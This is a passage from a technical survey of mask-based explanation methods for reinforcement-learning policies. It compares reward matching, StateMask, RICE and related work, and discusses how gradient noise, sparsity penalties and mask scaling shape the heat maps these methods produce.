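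If we add a second feature that has no effect on the policy, its reward gradient is exactly zero on every sample, because the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that feature is zero. Only the penalty then acts on its mask value, lowering it steadily to 0.

The first feature's gradient varies much more from sample to sample. At m = 0.5, the policy goes right 88% of the time, and without a baseline these samples contribute nothing to the reward term. The other 12% contribute 3.52 each. The average, 0.42, is the correct derivative, but most samples contain only the penalty's −0.1. At the optimum, the policy goes left in only about one sample in 39. If a batch contains no such sample, the reward term is zero and the update lowers m.

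The objective can also lead the mask to hide a feature that the policy uses. Suppose a third feature favours left, so that P(right) = sigmoid(4m₁ − 2m₃). With the full observation, P(right) = 0.88. Dimming the third feature raises P(right), which improves the match, and also reduces the penalty. Both terms therefore push m₃ to 0, even though the feature makes the policy less certain.

### Sampling the mask instead of the action

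A different way of training a mask from reward treats the mask itself as the action. The network outputs a probability qₚ of keeping each pixel, and the program draws a 0 or a 1 for each. The model processes the masked image, a reward r comes back, and the score-function gradient for pixel p is

r · (bₚ − qₚ)/(qₚ(1 − qₚ))

where bₚ is the sampled 0 or 1. Nothing in this formula differentiates the model, so queries alone are enough, and the approach would work on a policy that someone else has deployed.

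In the left-right example, keeping the relevant feature gives P(right) = 0.98 and removing it gives 0.50. The expected objective is now a straight line in q with slope 0.48 − 0.1 = 0.38, so q rises to 1 instead of settling at 0.91. The irrelevant feature again ends at 0, but its value fluctuates much more on the way. At q = 0.5, each sampled "left" pushes that value up or down by 2, depending on whether the sampled mask included the feature, and these pushes cancel only on average.

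Schulman, Heess and colleagues note that the variance of the score-function gradient often rises in proportion to the number of sampled values. A Duckietown mask has 19,200 values, compared with two for an action. Suppose that keeping one pixel raises the expected reward by 0.001, while the reward varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.3. At q = 0.5, the gradient for that pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.6 per sample, so about 360,000 samples of that image must be averaged to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. A mask network needs fewer because it shares its weights across pixels and images, but the disadvantage remains. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) still describes the score-function gradient in general as widely applicable and unbiased, with variance as its drawback.

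Researchers have mostly used sampled masks to explain classifiers. *Reinforcement Explanation Learning* (Agarwal, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) divides the image into a grid to reduce the number of choices. Its agent, RExL, picks one square at a time and replaces it with random noise. The reward at each step is minus the probability that the classifier still gives to the class, so the best strategy is to remove the evidence for the class as quickly as possible. Each square's saliency weight is the drop in probability when it is replaced, plus a discounted share of the later drops. Including later drops would help explain a policy that can steer by either lane marking. Removing the first marking changes little, but its weight includes a share of the drop when the second is removed.

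A RExL agent can specialise in one image, one class or a whole data set, and Agarwal and colleagues found that class-specific agents offered the best compromise between quality and scale. They believed RExL was the first method to explain a model's decisions by reinforcement learning. Whether it was first depends on how one classifies INVASE, a feature-selection method from 2019. As *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) describes it, INVASE samples a binary mask over the input features and trains the sampling network by policy gradient. Its loss adds the number of features kept to the difference between the model's predictions with all features and with only the selected ones. Its stated purpose was to reduce overfitting, but the procedure is very close to action matching with sampled masks.

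*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) introduces FEX, which samples the whole mask at once. FEX outputs a probability of keeping each feature and uses these probabilities as the saliency map. The reward for a sampled mask m on input x is f(m ⊙ x)/n, where f is the classifier's probability for the class and n is the number of features kept. Dividing by n strongly favours small masks, since a mask with half as many features can lose almost half the probability and still score higher. FEX is trained with PPO, using a second network's prediction of the reward as a baseline. A further term ties the average keep-probability for each class to the classifier's probability for that class. Without this term, the maps for "golden retriever" and "Siamese cat" on the same photograph were similar.

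Pan and colleagues tested FEX by deleting the most important features first and measuring the area under the classifier's accuracy curve, where lower is better. After one pass over 1.3 million images, which took about five hours on one GPU, FEX scored 0.322, and the best of six other methods scored 0.365. After training on 50,000 images, FEX scored 0.357. When the least important features were deleted first, the version trained on 50,000 images did worse than five of the six other methods. Sampling five masks per image instead of one improved the score from 0.338 to 0.322, and sampling ten brought no further gain. FEX's need for data is consistent with a noisy gradient, though a more varied training set would also help any mask network. For SSINet, which uses exact gradients, 50,000 frames were enough, but they covered a much narrower range of images.

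Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of gradient on the same driving policy. RL-in-RL's gradient should be much less noisy where backpropagation through the policy is possible.

### Two actions from one state

Reward matching needs the reward for two different actions in the same state. A simulator can save its state, try one action, then go back and try the other, but a physical robot can't. The "vine" procedure in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) also compares several actions from one state, so it works only where the system can return to any chosen state. Each sample in reward matching takes up to 2K simulator steps, so a batch of 1,000 samples with a window of K = 10 steps would need up to 20,000, whereas action matching needs none once the recordings exist.

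A deterministic frozen policy poses a different problem because the score-function gradient requires ã to be a random draw. Yang and colleagues write both actions as deterministic outputs of the policy. Policies trained with PPO already define a distribution to sample from, but with a deterministic policy the researcher has to add noise. Schulman, Heess and colleagues point out that the score-function gradient has no deterministic limit. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the score (a − μ)/σ² has a typical size of 1/σ, so it grows from about 10 at σ = 0.1 to about 100 at σ = 0.01.

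With added noise, even the full observation no longer matches perfectly. This is fairly harmless on an open road. If the reward changes linearly with the steering angle, noise of a fixed size adds the same amount to the expected squared gap for every mask, so the best mask does not change. Near an obstacle, the reward can drop sharply, and the best mask then depends on how much noise the researcher adds. Sampling the mask would avoid the problem, because the random masks already make the actions vary.

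Random rewards can be a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues write the reward as a fixed function of state and action, but many environments are partly random. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the documentation for a widely used Atari interface, some versions of the games repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one 25% of the time. The same choice of action in the same state can then earn different rewards.

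This can make matching favor the wrong action. Suppose the original action earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the policy takes the same action on the masked observation and the simulator draws again, the two rewards differ by 2 half the time, so the expected squared gap is 2. Another action that always earns 0.5 has an expected squared gap of 1.25. The mask network would learn to make the policy switch to this second action, even though it earns half as much on average.

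The usual remedy is to give both branches the same random numbers. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* recommends this to reduce the noise in comparisons between actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) does the same when it replays an episode in the simulator with one action changed. In a game, this means restoring the random number generator along with the rest of the game's state. Identical actions then always earn identical rewards, so an unmasked observation gets a perfect score, as it should. This requires even more control over the simulator than trying two actions does.

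### Sparse rewards

In many games the reward is zero on nearly every step. Yang and colleagues counted how often this happens in three Atari games, over 100 random seeds:

| Game | Steps per episode | Steps with non-zero reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1,634 | 22 | 1.36% |
| Space Invaders | 921 | 33 | 3.59% |
| Breakout | 1,357 | 59 | 4.37% |

If both actions earn zero, then r̃ = 0 whatever the mask hides, and only the sparsity penalty affects the mask. On most steps in Pong, one-step matching therefore gives no information about what the policy needs to see. The true share of useful steps is probably far below 1.36%, because a point is scored when the ball leaves the screen, and by then no movement of the paddle can change the result. Both actions earn the same −1, so the rewards match again. The best mask for Pong under the one-step objective is therefore nearly blank.

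Yang and colleagues give two replies. One is that their experiments already include these games and the method worked on them. The masks they show are far from blank, and in Breakout they mark the ball and the paddle. But if the reward term is zero almost everywhere, it can hardly have kept those pixels visible. Training may have stopped before the penalty erased the mask, or the code may differ from the published objective. Training a second mask with r̃ set to zero throughout would show how much the reward contributes, but Yang and colleagues report no such test. The masks are therefore weak evidence that reward matching works with sparse rewards.

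They also reply that the K-step version can use sparse rewards, since a longer window is more likely to contain one. This is right in principle, but the window has to be long. Points in Pong are about 73 steps apart on average. If they were evenly spaced, a 10-step window would contain one only 14% of the time. A 73-step window would take up to 146 simulator steps per sample.

Even then, the comparison may not reveal that the mask hid something important, because the frozen policy gets the full image back after one masked action. Suppose the mask hides the ball and the paddle moves the wrong way for one step. On the next step the policy sees the ball again, corrects the movement and usually still returns it. Both branches then score the same, so the mask is not penalized for hiding the ball. The scores differ only when there is no time left to recover.

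Longer windows also add noise. If the paddle meets the ball at a slightly different spot, the rally changes, and a point 60 steps later may go the other way for reasons that have little to do with the mask. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* explains that every term in the reward adds to the variance, including terms the sampled choice hardly affects. Yang and colleagues show K-step masks only for Duckietown, where every step has an informative reward. The K-step version is a reasonable proposal for games like Pong, but it has not been tested on them.

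### Related work in 2025 and 2026

No direct successor to RL-in-RL seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Researchers who study robot policies judge masks by reward-like measures, but they tend to choose the masks themselves. *VLA-Trace* (2026), for example, covers the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background in the camera image and records how often the robot still completes its task.

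The most closely related work is on text. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network, HiLight, to choose which words in a long document to highlight for a frozen language model. HiLight samples a binary mask over the words and is trained only on how well the language model then does its task, so it doesn't need the model's gradients. For each document, it samples four masks and compares each one's reward with the average of the four instead of using a critic. A budget limits the highlights to 15% or 25% of the text. In some cases, the highlights agreed well with the evidence that human annotators had marked, with an F1 score of up to 0.78.

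Unlike a saliency mask, HiLight keeps the text outside its highlights, and it is rewarded for good answers rather than unchanged ones. When Li and colleagues deleted everything outside the highlights, results improved on product recommendation but got worse on HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining several passages. The model had evidently been using text that HiLight didn't highlight. The highlights also improved the answers of language models that weren't used in training, which suggests that they reflect where the evidence is in a document more than how one particular model processes it.

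## Matching the return or maximising it

HiLight learns highlights that make a language model's answers as good as possible, while RL-in-RL learns masks that leave a policy's reward unchanged. Both objectives can also be defined over whole episodes. Let η be the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. *Return matching* minimises |η_masked − η_original|, and *return maximising* makes η_masked as high as possible. The fullest analysis of the difference concerns masks over time steps, which mark when a policy's actions matter, rather than masks over pixels.

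For a perfect policy the two objectives agree, because no mask can raise its return. They can differ for a weak policy. Suppose a driving policy brakes whenever it sees a red billboard, and earns 60 per episode on full images. It also earns 60 with a mask that keeps the lane markings and the billboard. If the mask keeps only the lane markings, the policy earns 90, because the car no longer brakes for the billboard. Return maximising favours the mask without the billboard, and so does the sparsity penalty. Someone trying to find out why the car keeps braking would then see only lane markings in the heat map. Return matching counts the extra 30 as an error, so the billboard stays in the mask unless keeping it adds more than 30 to the sparsity penalty.

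### StateMask

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed *StateMask* to find the steps of an episode that decide its result. Its mask network takes the current observation and outputs the probability of masking that step. At a masked step, the program replaces the frozen policy's action with a random choice from the other available actions. The less likely the network is to mask a step, the more important the step is.

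In Pong, for example, the paddle can move randomly while the ball travels towards the opponent, but a random move just before the ball comes back will probably lose the point. A mask network that preserves the return therefore has to avoid randomising the actions in those last moments.

During training, the frozen policy is part of the environment, and the action is whether to mask. The method therefore needs only the policy's observations and actions, not its gradients or value function. The score-function gradient should also be much less noisy than for sampled pixel masks, because there is only one yes-or-no choice per step.

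### Keeping the return from oscillating

A simple way to match the return is to raise η_masked whenever it is below the original return and lower it whenever it is above, but this may never converge. If the original return is 0.80 and each update moves η_masked by 0.10, η_masked can alternate between 0.75 and 0.85 indefinitely.

Cheng and colleagues therefore look for updates that cannot widen the gap. An update is safe if

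η_old ≤ η_new ≤ 2η_original − η_old

where η_old and η_new are the masked returns before and after it. The upper limit is as far above the original return as η_old is below it. With an original return of 0.80 and η_old = 0.70, the new return can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90.

Nobody knows η_new before running the updated mask network, so the method uses an estimate L from *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. The estimate takes the advantages recorded with the old network and weights them by the new network's probabilities. Its error is at most C·KL, where C is a constant and KL is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two networks' probabilities differ, over all states. The update is therefore certain to be safe if

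L − C·KL ≥ η_old and L + C·KL ≤ 2η_original − η_old

If L is 0.78 and the error is at most 0.05, the new return is between 0.73 and 0.83, which is within the limits. As long as every update meets both conditions, the gap never grows, although it may not shrink to zero. In practice, C makes the updates very small, so the code limits them with PPO's clipping instead, which makes the guarantee approximate. The gap still falls steadily during training in all ten games that Cheng and colleagues tested.

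A multiplier λ enforces the upper limit. Training the mask network maximises (1 − λ)·L plus a bonus for masking. λ starts at 0, grows while L is above the limit (less a small margin), and otherwise shrinks back towards 0. Once λ passes 1, the factor 1 − λ is negative, so training lowers the return instead of raising it. Because λ builds up over several updates, one small overshoot need not reverse the direction of training, whereas under the simple scheme it would.

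The guarantee only covers masked returns that start below the original return, but a weak policy can lead to a masked return that starts above it. If the masked return is 0.90 and the original is 0.80, the lower limit is 0.90 and the upper limit is 0.70, so no update can satisfy both. Only λ then brings the return back down.

The objective must also encourage masking, since a network that masks nothing matches the return perfectly. The formal version requires the average masking probability to be at least a constant c. The code replaces this requirement with the bonus, which is the masking probability multiplied by a weight w.

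### Results on ten games

Cheng and colleagues estimated each return from 500 episodes and reported the gap as a percentage of the original return:

| Game | Bonus weight w | Return error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 | 0.00 |
| StarCraft II | 0 | 0.40 |
| Pong | 0.0001 | 0.89 |
| Connect 4 | 0.001 | 2.09 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0 | 2.58 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 5.56 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.00001 | 6.43 |
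| Kick-And-Defend | 0 | 7.78 |
| Breakthrough | 0.001 | 11.02 |
| DouDizhu | 0.001 | 14.98 |

The mean error is 5.17% and the largest, in the card game DouDizhu, is 14.98%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing what share of steps the network masked, which Cheng and colleagues plot for only two games. In five games w is zero, so the objective doesn't reward masking. The average error in those games is 3.3%, against 7.1% in the other five, perhaps because the return is easier to match when masking isn't rewarded. Some errors are also too small to mean much. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated robot tries to run past another, the 2.58% error is a difference of about 0.003 in return, while the original return varied by 0.01 between repeats.

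The fidelity test asks whether the steps marked as important really are. It takes the top 10% to 40% of steps in a recorded episode and finds the longest unbroken run among them. The program replays the episode up to that run, plays random actions until the run ends, and then lets the policy finish. The score is

log(reward change / largest possible change) − log(length of run / length of episode)

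so a large change from a short run scores best. If randomising 5% of an episode causes half the largest possible change, the score is log(0.5/0.05) = 2.3.

StateMask scored highest in every game and at every percentage. The other methods were EDGE, which fits a separate statistical model to recorded episodes, and two that use the policy's value estimates. StateMask had an advantage because it was trained on the effects of random actions, which the test also measures. Still, the scores show that its ranking of steps helps predict where random actions do damage. When Cheng and colleagues attacked the Pong agent at 10% of its steps, its win rate fell by 84.9 points when they used StateMask to choose the steps and by 63.0 when they used EDGE. In Connect 4 the difference was much smaller, 35.4 points against 33.3.

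They also showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shoot-out, with the critical steps highlighted by each of the four methods. 71% said StateMask's explanation best matched their intuition for a near-optimal agent, and 59% said so for a weaker one. About 29% of them were experts in explaining reinforcement learning, and 20% had never heard of the field. As with VisionMask's study, agreement with intuition is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, particularly for an agent that plays badly in ways people may not expect.

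### Maximising the return of a weak agent

In the supplement to *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues trained a second mask network, PPOMask, to maximise the masked return, with the same kind of bonus for masking. They applied both methods to weak agents. For Pong, Connect 4 and the board game Breakthrough, they took policies from halfway through training, and for Kick-And-Defend they used the kicker with the lowest win rate of three.

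| Game | Original return | Error with matching (%) | Error with maximising (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.18 | 2.57 | 3.86 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.09 | 5.34 | 7.53 |
| Connect 4 | 0.52 | 3.05 | 5.77 |
| Breakthrough | −0.39 | 12.89 | 28.57 |

Maximising the return gave larger errors because the masked agents played better than the originals. This isn't surprising, since only StateMask was trained to keep the error small. More importantly, PPOMask also did poorly on the fidelity test. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it masks the steps where the policy blunders, because a random action there may prevent a loss. Those steps then look unimportant, although they are the reason the agent loses.

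StateMask did mark such steps. In a lost game of Pong, it highlighted the moment when the paddle moved too far up and missed the ball. In Connect 4, it highlighted the second-to-last move, when the agent played in the seventh column, after which it could not avoid losing. Playing in the second column would have given it a chance to win. These examples were selected, but they show the kind of fault that someone debugging a policy needs to see.

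### RICE and the case for maximising

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, nevertheless switched to maximising. RICE tries to improve policies whose training has stalled, by using a mask network to find critical steps and restarting some training episodes from them. Its simpler objective depends on an assumption that, in every state s, a random action has an average advantage of at most zero:

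E[A(s, a_random)] ≤ 0

If p(s) is the probability of masking in state s, the change in return is

η_masked − η_original = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ p(s) · A(s, a_random) ]

where the average is over random actions and the states the masked agent visits, with later states discounted. Unmasked steps drop out because the policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. Under the assumption nothing in the average over states can be positive, so the masked return cannot exceed the original. Making it as high as possible is then the same as bringing it as close as possible.

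RICE therefore needs neither λ nor an estimate of the original return. It trains the mask network with ordinary PPO and adds a bonus α to the reward at each masked step. On average across eight tasks, this took 16.8% less training time than StateMask, with similar fidelity scores.

The argument for the assumption is that a trained policy performs much better than a random one. This is usually true over a whole episode, but the assumption has to hold in every state. The Connect 4 blunder is a counterexample. When a move guarantees a loss, every alternative is at least as good and one is better, so the average advantage of a random alternative is positive. PPOMask's results also suggest that the assumption can fail, since a masked agent can beat the original only if it fails in some state. This is a difficulty for RICE because it is meant for imperfect policies.

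Maximising the return may do limited harm in practice. In one driving example, RICE marked the step at which the car cut across two lanes, which led to a later collision, so maximising did not hide that mistake. A maximising mask over time steps hides a mistake only if random actions do better on average, and random steering during a lane change could easily do worse.

RICE's shortcut is hard to justify for pixel masks. The same formula applies, but the action now comes from the policy's response to a masked image instead of from a fixed random distribution, so the mask network can search for images that lead to better actions. The masked return is guaranteed not to exceed the original only if every mask the network could produce leads to actions with an average advantage of at most zero. This is true for a perfect policy but not for the policy that brakes at billboards. Real masks also give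 some evidence against it. Shi and colleagues trained their mask only to match actions, yet the masked policy earned more than the original on every lane-following map except one.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Return matching also has a weakness, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because helpful and harmful steps in the same episode can cancel in the total return. Suppose the policy's action at a junction earns 5 more than a random action would, and its action on a later bend earns 5 less. Masking either step alone changes the return by 5, but masking both leaves it unchanged and earns the masking bonus for both steps. The best mask therefore marks both as unimportant.

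Cancellation can also happen between episodes, because η is an average. If a policy wins half its games, a mask that turns every win into a loss and every loss into a win matches the return exactly. A complete reversal is unlikely, but the objective also wouldn't penalise a mask that turned a few wins into losses and as many losses into wins.

Measuring each step separately prevents a gain at one step from offsetting a loss at another. LazyMDP, one of the value-based methods in the StateMask comparison, scores a step by the gap between the best action's Q-value and the average Q-value, which is never negative. But this requires accurate Q-values, and LazyMDP had lower fidelity than StateMask in all ten games. The per-step reward matching of Yang and colleagues also prevents offsetting, because it squares each difference before averaging.

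### Masks for several agents

StateMask explains one agent at a time and treats any others as part of the environment. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to teams with a method called EMAI. At each step, EMAI chooses which members of a team of frozen policies should act randomly, and it learns these choices jointly. One part of its loss trains the masks to maximise the team's return plus a masking bonus, and another penalises the squared difference between the original return and the estimated masked return. If the masked team outperforms the original, the two parts conflict, and their relative weight determines which has more influence.

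In seven tasks, randomising the actions of the agent that EMAI ranked as most important changed the team's reward more than randomising those of the agent chosen by any other method. In a StarCraft battle with 27 units against 30, the other methods did little better than picking an agent at random, and sometimes did worse. This test also uses the same random actions as the training.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) has agents share information about masked states so they can avoid exploring the same ones again. Its stated objective is to minimise E|R − R_masked|, where R is an agent's return. Because the absolute value is inside the average, a game that masking turns from a win into a loss would not cancel out one that it turns from a loss into a win. Changes within a single episode could still cancel. As in reward matching, the masked and unmasked runs would have to use the same random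 numbers.

MAGIC-MASK replaces this objective with the squared difference between the average mask output and 0.5, which does not involve reward. The algorithm also includes a term for preserving reward, but the paper gives no formula for it. The objective in the appendix includes the return, as in return maximising. The policies learn at the same time as the masks, so there is no frozen policy whose return the masks could match.

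The results reported for MAGIC-MASK also provide little evidence about return matching. Its "final average reward" in Connect 4 is 40.2, against 37.6, 36.2, 35.8 and 24.8 for four other methods. Those last four numbers are identical to the gains in win rate that Cheng and colleagues reported for the same methods after retraining a weak Connect 4 agent. A gain in win rate is a different quantity from an average reward, so the comparison is unreliable.

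### Return matching for observation masks

Much of StateMask's method would work for images. The limits on η_new involve only returns, and the error bound on L holds for any two stochastic policies, so both apply to a frozen policy behind a mask network. Because every training episode would run entirely on masked observations, the mask network, unlike RL-in-RL's, would learn from images reached after steering errors have accumulated.

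However, a pixel version would be harder to train. It would have to produce thousands of mask values per frame instead of making one choice per step, so it would probably need to backpropagate through the frozen policy rather than only query it.

Gains and losses could also cancel in more ways. A mask could hide part of the white line, lowering the car's return by 10, and also hide a distracting billboard, raising it by 10. The return would then match the original even though both features affect the driving. Adding a per-step reward term would help, because the two changes usually affect the reward at different moments.

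A useful way to look for faults in a policy would be to train one pixel mask to match its return and another to maximise it. Regions that only the matching mask keeps, like the red billboard, may contain features that make the policy drive worse. Nobody appears to have tried this.

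## Sparsity and the scaling of the mask's output

A mask of all ones preserves the return perfectly, but its heat map is one solid colour. Yang and colleagues call this "attention degradation". More training cannot fix it, because no other mask scores better when matching is the only objective.

The sparsity penalty, α‖m‖₁, favors smaller masks that preserve the reward over the all-ones mask, which also preserves it. Under the L1 norm, lowering a mask value from 0.05 to 0.04 reduces the penalty as much as lowering it from 0.95 to 0.94. If the penalty used squared values, the first change would reduce it only 1/21 as much as the second, so it would do little to bring small mask values to 0 for pixels the policy doesn't need. Counting the pixels above 0 would measure sparsity most directly, but the count has no useful gradient because it jumps when a value reaches 0 and is flat everywhere else.

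### Varying α

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on AirRaid, an Atari game in which the player shoots at aircraft above a row of buildings, varying α from 0 to 0.4. At α = 0, the mask highlighted almost the whole screen. As α increased, the background and the buildings faded. The player and the aircraft also got dimmer but remained the brightest parts of the mask. They show example masks for each setting without the masked returns, so it is unclear how much the sparser masks reduced the reward.

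Shi and colleagues used a sweep over α to rank features. The longer a feature stays visible as α rises, the more the policy presumably depends on it, but the order also reflects the feature's size. With an averaged penalty, a feature is worth keeping only while the error from hiding it exceeds α times the share of the image it covers. For example, a truck that covers 10% of the image and adds 0.010 to the error when hidden drops out at α = 0.1, while a lane marking that covers 1% and adds 0.002 drops out at α = 0.2. The sweep ranks the marking first, although hiding the truck adds five times as much error, because it measures importance per pixel. Each value of α also requires another training run.

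### Why α has no natural unit

The weight α sets how much reward a pixel is worth, and nothing in the task determines what α should be. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, identify the same problem with masks for image classifiers. They write that the model's response and the mask's area are "not commensurate", so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them.

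Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which driving policy is best, but it multiplies squared reward differences by 100, so α has to be 100 times as large to give the same mask. Under the driving reward of Almási and colleagues, a good step might earn 1 and leaving the track earns −40, so a single such mistake adds 41² = 1,681 to the squared error. For Atari, Yang and colleagues normalise rewards to −1, 0 and 1, so no one-step squared error can exceed 4. An α of 0.1 is negligible next to 1,681 but not next to 4. Many implementations of PPO also divide the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch. This removes the dependence on reward scale, but α is then weighed against a quantity whose scaling changes from batch to batch.

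If the code sums the mask values, the sparsity penalty grows with image size. An object that fills 1% of the picture adds about 71α on an 84-by-84 Atari screen and 192α on a Duckietown image. If the code averages the values, the object adds 0.01α on both. For Duckietown, an averaged penalty with α = 0.04 is equivalent to a summed one with α of about 0.000002.

Published sparsity weights are therefore hard to compare. Shi, Huang and colleagues give 0.04 in the SSINet paper, but the example commands in their accompanying code, *SSINet*, use 0.02 for Duckietown and 0.005 for Enduro. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 in one of their AirRaid tests. If they had summed the mask's values, a mask of all ones would have incurred a penalty of 706, so they presumably averaged too. Reporting the share of the image that a mask keeps and the masked return would be more informative, because neither measure depends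 on how the code computes the penalty.

### The sigmoid and the rescaled output

The last layer of the mask network has to turn an unbounded score z at each pixel into a mask value. The usual choice is the sigmoid, m = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps every value strictly between 0 and 1 and so never removes a pixel completely. A score of −4 gives 0.018, and a score of −6 gives 0.0025.

The slope of the sigmoid is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at m = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at m = 0.01 or m = 0.99. The penalty has a constant gradient with respect to the mask value, but its gradient with respect to the score is multiplied by this slope, so it is about 25 times smaller at m = 0.01 than at m = 0.5. Under plain gradient descent on one pixel's score, a small m shrinks at a rate proportional to m². Each halving takes about twice as long as the one before, so background pixels fade quickly at first and then slowly.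 The reward term's gradient is multiplied by the same slope, so a pixel dimmed by mistake is also slow to brighten.

Yang and colleagues add another layer after the sigmoid:

m = ReLU((x − β)/(1 − β))

Here x is the sigmoid's output, β is a constant with 0 ≤ β < 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. With β = 0.1, an x of 0.08 gives −0.02/0.9, which becomes 0, so the mask can now contain exact zeros. An x of 0.55 gives 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, and an x of 1 stays at 1.

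The slope of this layer is 1/(1 − β) above β, or 1.11 when β is 0.1, and 0 below it. If x is 0.08, a small change in x leaves m at 0, so neither the penalty nor the reward term has any gradient at that pixel. In a mask optimised pixel by pixel, the pixel would stay hidden permanently. A mask network can still recover it, because the decoder weights are shared across pixels and images, and updates from other pixels can raise this pixel's x. If every pixel in every image fell below β, training would stop. With β at 0.6, this would happen from the start in a new network whose sigmoid outputs are all near 0.5.

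Yang and colleagues introduced β to speed up convergence, and they concluded from AirRaid that it has no other effect. With α fixed at 0.1, values of β from 0 to 0.3 gave nearly identical masks. Their conclusion is plausible because the rescaled layer can produce every value the sigmoid can, plus exact zeros, so the best mask is almost the same for any β. The ReLU mainly shortens the long final phase of training in which unneeded pixels fade toward zero.

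The missing gradient could still cause problems when rewards are sparse. Many batches then contain no evidence that any pixel matters, and in those batches the penalty lowers the mask values of even the most important pixels. Several such batches in a row could push an important pixel's value below β, after which new evidence could raise it only through the shared weights. A few example masks from one game aren't enough to rule this out.

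### What a value of 0.4 means

A mask value of 0.4 means that the policy receives the pixel at 40% of its brightness, not that the pixel is 40% as important as one with a value of 1. The L1 penalty favors dimming even pixels that the policy needs. If the car holds its lane just as well with the white line at 40% brightness, dimming the line cuts its L1 penalty by 60% without reducing the reward. The best mask value can be below 1 even for the only feature the policy uses, as in the earlier left-right example.

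How far the mask can dim a pixel depends on the pixel's original brightness. Suppose the policy responds fully to any lane marking with a brightness of at least 0.36. White paint with a brightness of 0.9 then needs a mask value of 0.4, while duller yellow paint with a brightness of 0.6 needs a mask value of 0.6. The yellow line looks more important in the heat map, although the policy relies on both equally. Mask values also depend on α, as the fading of the player and the aircraft in AirRaid illustrates.

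Dimming also removes less information than the number suggests. Someone who received an image at a uniform 40% brightness could restore it by multiplying by 2.5. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2023) describes a mask, also with an L1 penalty, that blends the image with random noise ε instead:

s̃ = m ⊙ s + (1 − m) ⊙ ε

At m = 0.4, the mask scales the pixel's value by 0.4 and the noise by 0.6, and no multiplication can separate them again, so intermediate values hide information. But that method trains the mask alongside the network that processes the noisy images, so the network can adapt to the noise. The noise itself might make a frozen policy drive badly, since the policy can't adapt to it.

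### Fixing how much the mask keeps

Fong and colleagues avoid having to set a trade-off between pixels and output by choosing the mask's area in advance. They sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a template of zeros followed by ones, in which the ones make up the chosen share. For example, if the mask values are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 and the target is 50%, the sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the template is 0, 0, 1 and 1. The sum of squared differences is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. Reducing this sum pushes the top half of the values toward 1 and the rest toward 0, so it also discourages masks that only dim pixels. The term still has a weight, but they make it so large that its exact value hardly matters.

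They repeat the search for areas from 5% to 80% of the image, and take the smallest area that gives an output at least as high as the full image does. For a policy, one could look for the smallest share of the image that preserves, say, 95% of the return. Anyone could interpret that number without knowing α. But the search takes a lot of compute, because each area requires 1,600 gradient steps per image, and a mask network would need a separate training run for each area. A fixed share also doesn't suit every frame. An empty road may need 2% of the pixels and a busy intersection 10%, so a mask that always keeps 5% includes irrelevant pixels on the road and hides needed ones at the intersection.

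VisionMask's area loss also has a target, and Zuo and colleagues tested three values of it on Mario. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.4 left the insertion score at about 57 but reduced a measure of the mask's concentration from 79.0 to 58.6 and then 48.1, so the smallest target was the best of the three. The default of 0.1 scores 67.6 in their other comparisons, so another setting probably differed in this test. Using the area loss from Explainer, which sets a minimum area as well as a maximum, lowered the insertion score from 67.6 to 64.3.

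*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) builds masks into a policy to switch off connections between parts of the image inside an attention network. The loss includes (a − f)², where f is the share of paths through the network that stay open and a is the target, usually 5%. At that target, the penalty is the same for keeping 1% as for keeping 9%. The target is easy to understand, but the term's strength relative to the reward still has to be chosen. Horsch and colleagues found that a wide range of targets worked in their games, although they know of no efficient way to find the best one. StateMask's formal constraint applies only to an average over states, so a pixel mask with a similar constraint could keep more of a crowded frame than of an empty one.

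Thresholding a saliency map takes the least computation. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) computes a gradient-based saliency map, sets the highest-scoring pixels to 1 and sets the others to 0. The cut-off is a quantile, so a mask that keeps the top 5% of a Duckietown image always keeps 960 pixels. This needs no penalty and no search. However, a threshold is flat except at the cut-off, so it passes no gradient back to the map. Bertoin and colleagues instead use the finished mask as a label and train a decoder to predict it. The mask also has the weaknesses of the saliency map, which can miss features that substitute for each other.

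### Binary masks

In a binary mask, every pixel is either visible or hidden, so there is no dimming to interpret. The difficulty is in training it, because a random draw of 0 or 1 has no derivative, and the score-function gradient is very noisy with thousands of pixels. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the draw with a smooth function. If q is the probability of keeping a pixel and u is a random number between 0 and 1, then

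m = sigmoid( (log(q/(1 − q)) + log(u/(1 − u))) / τ )

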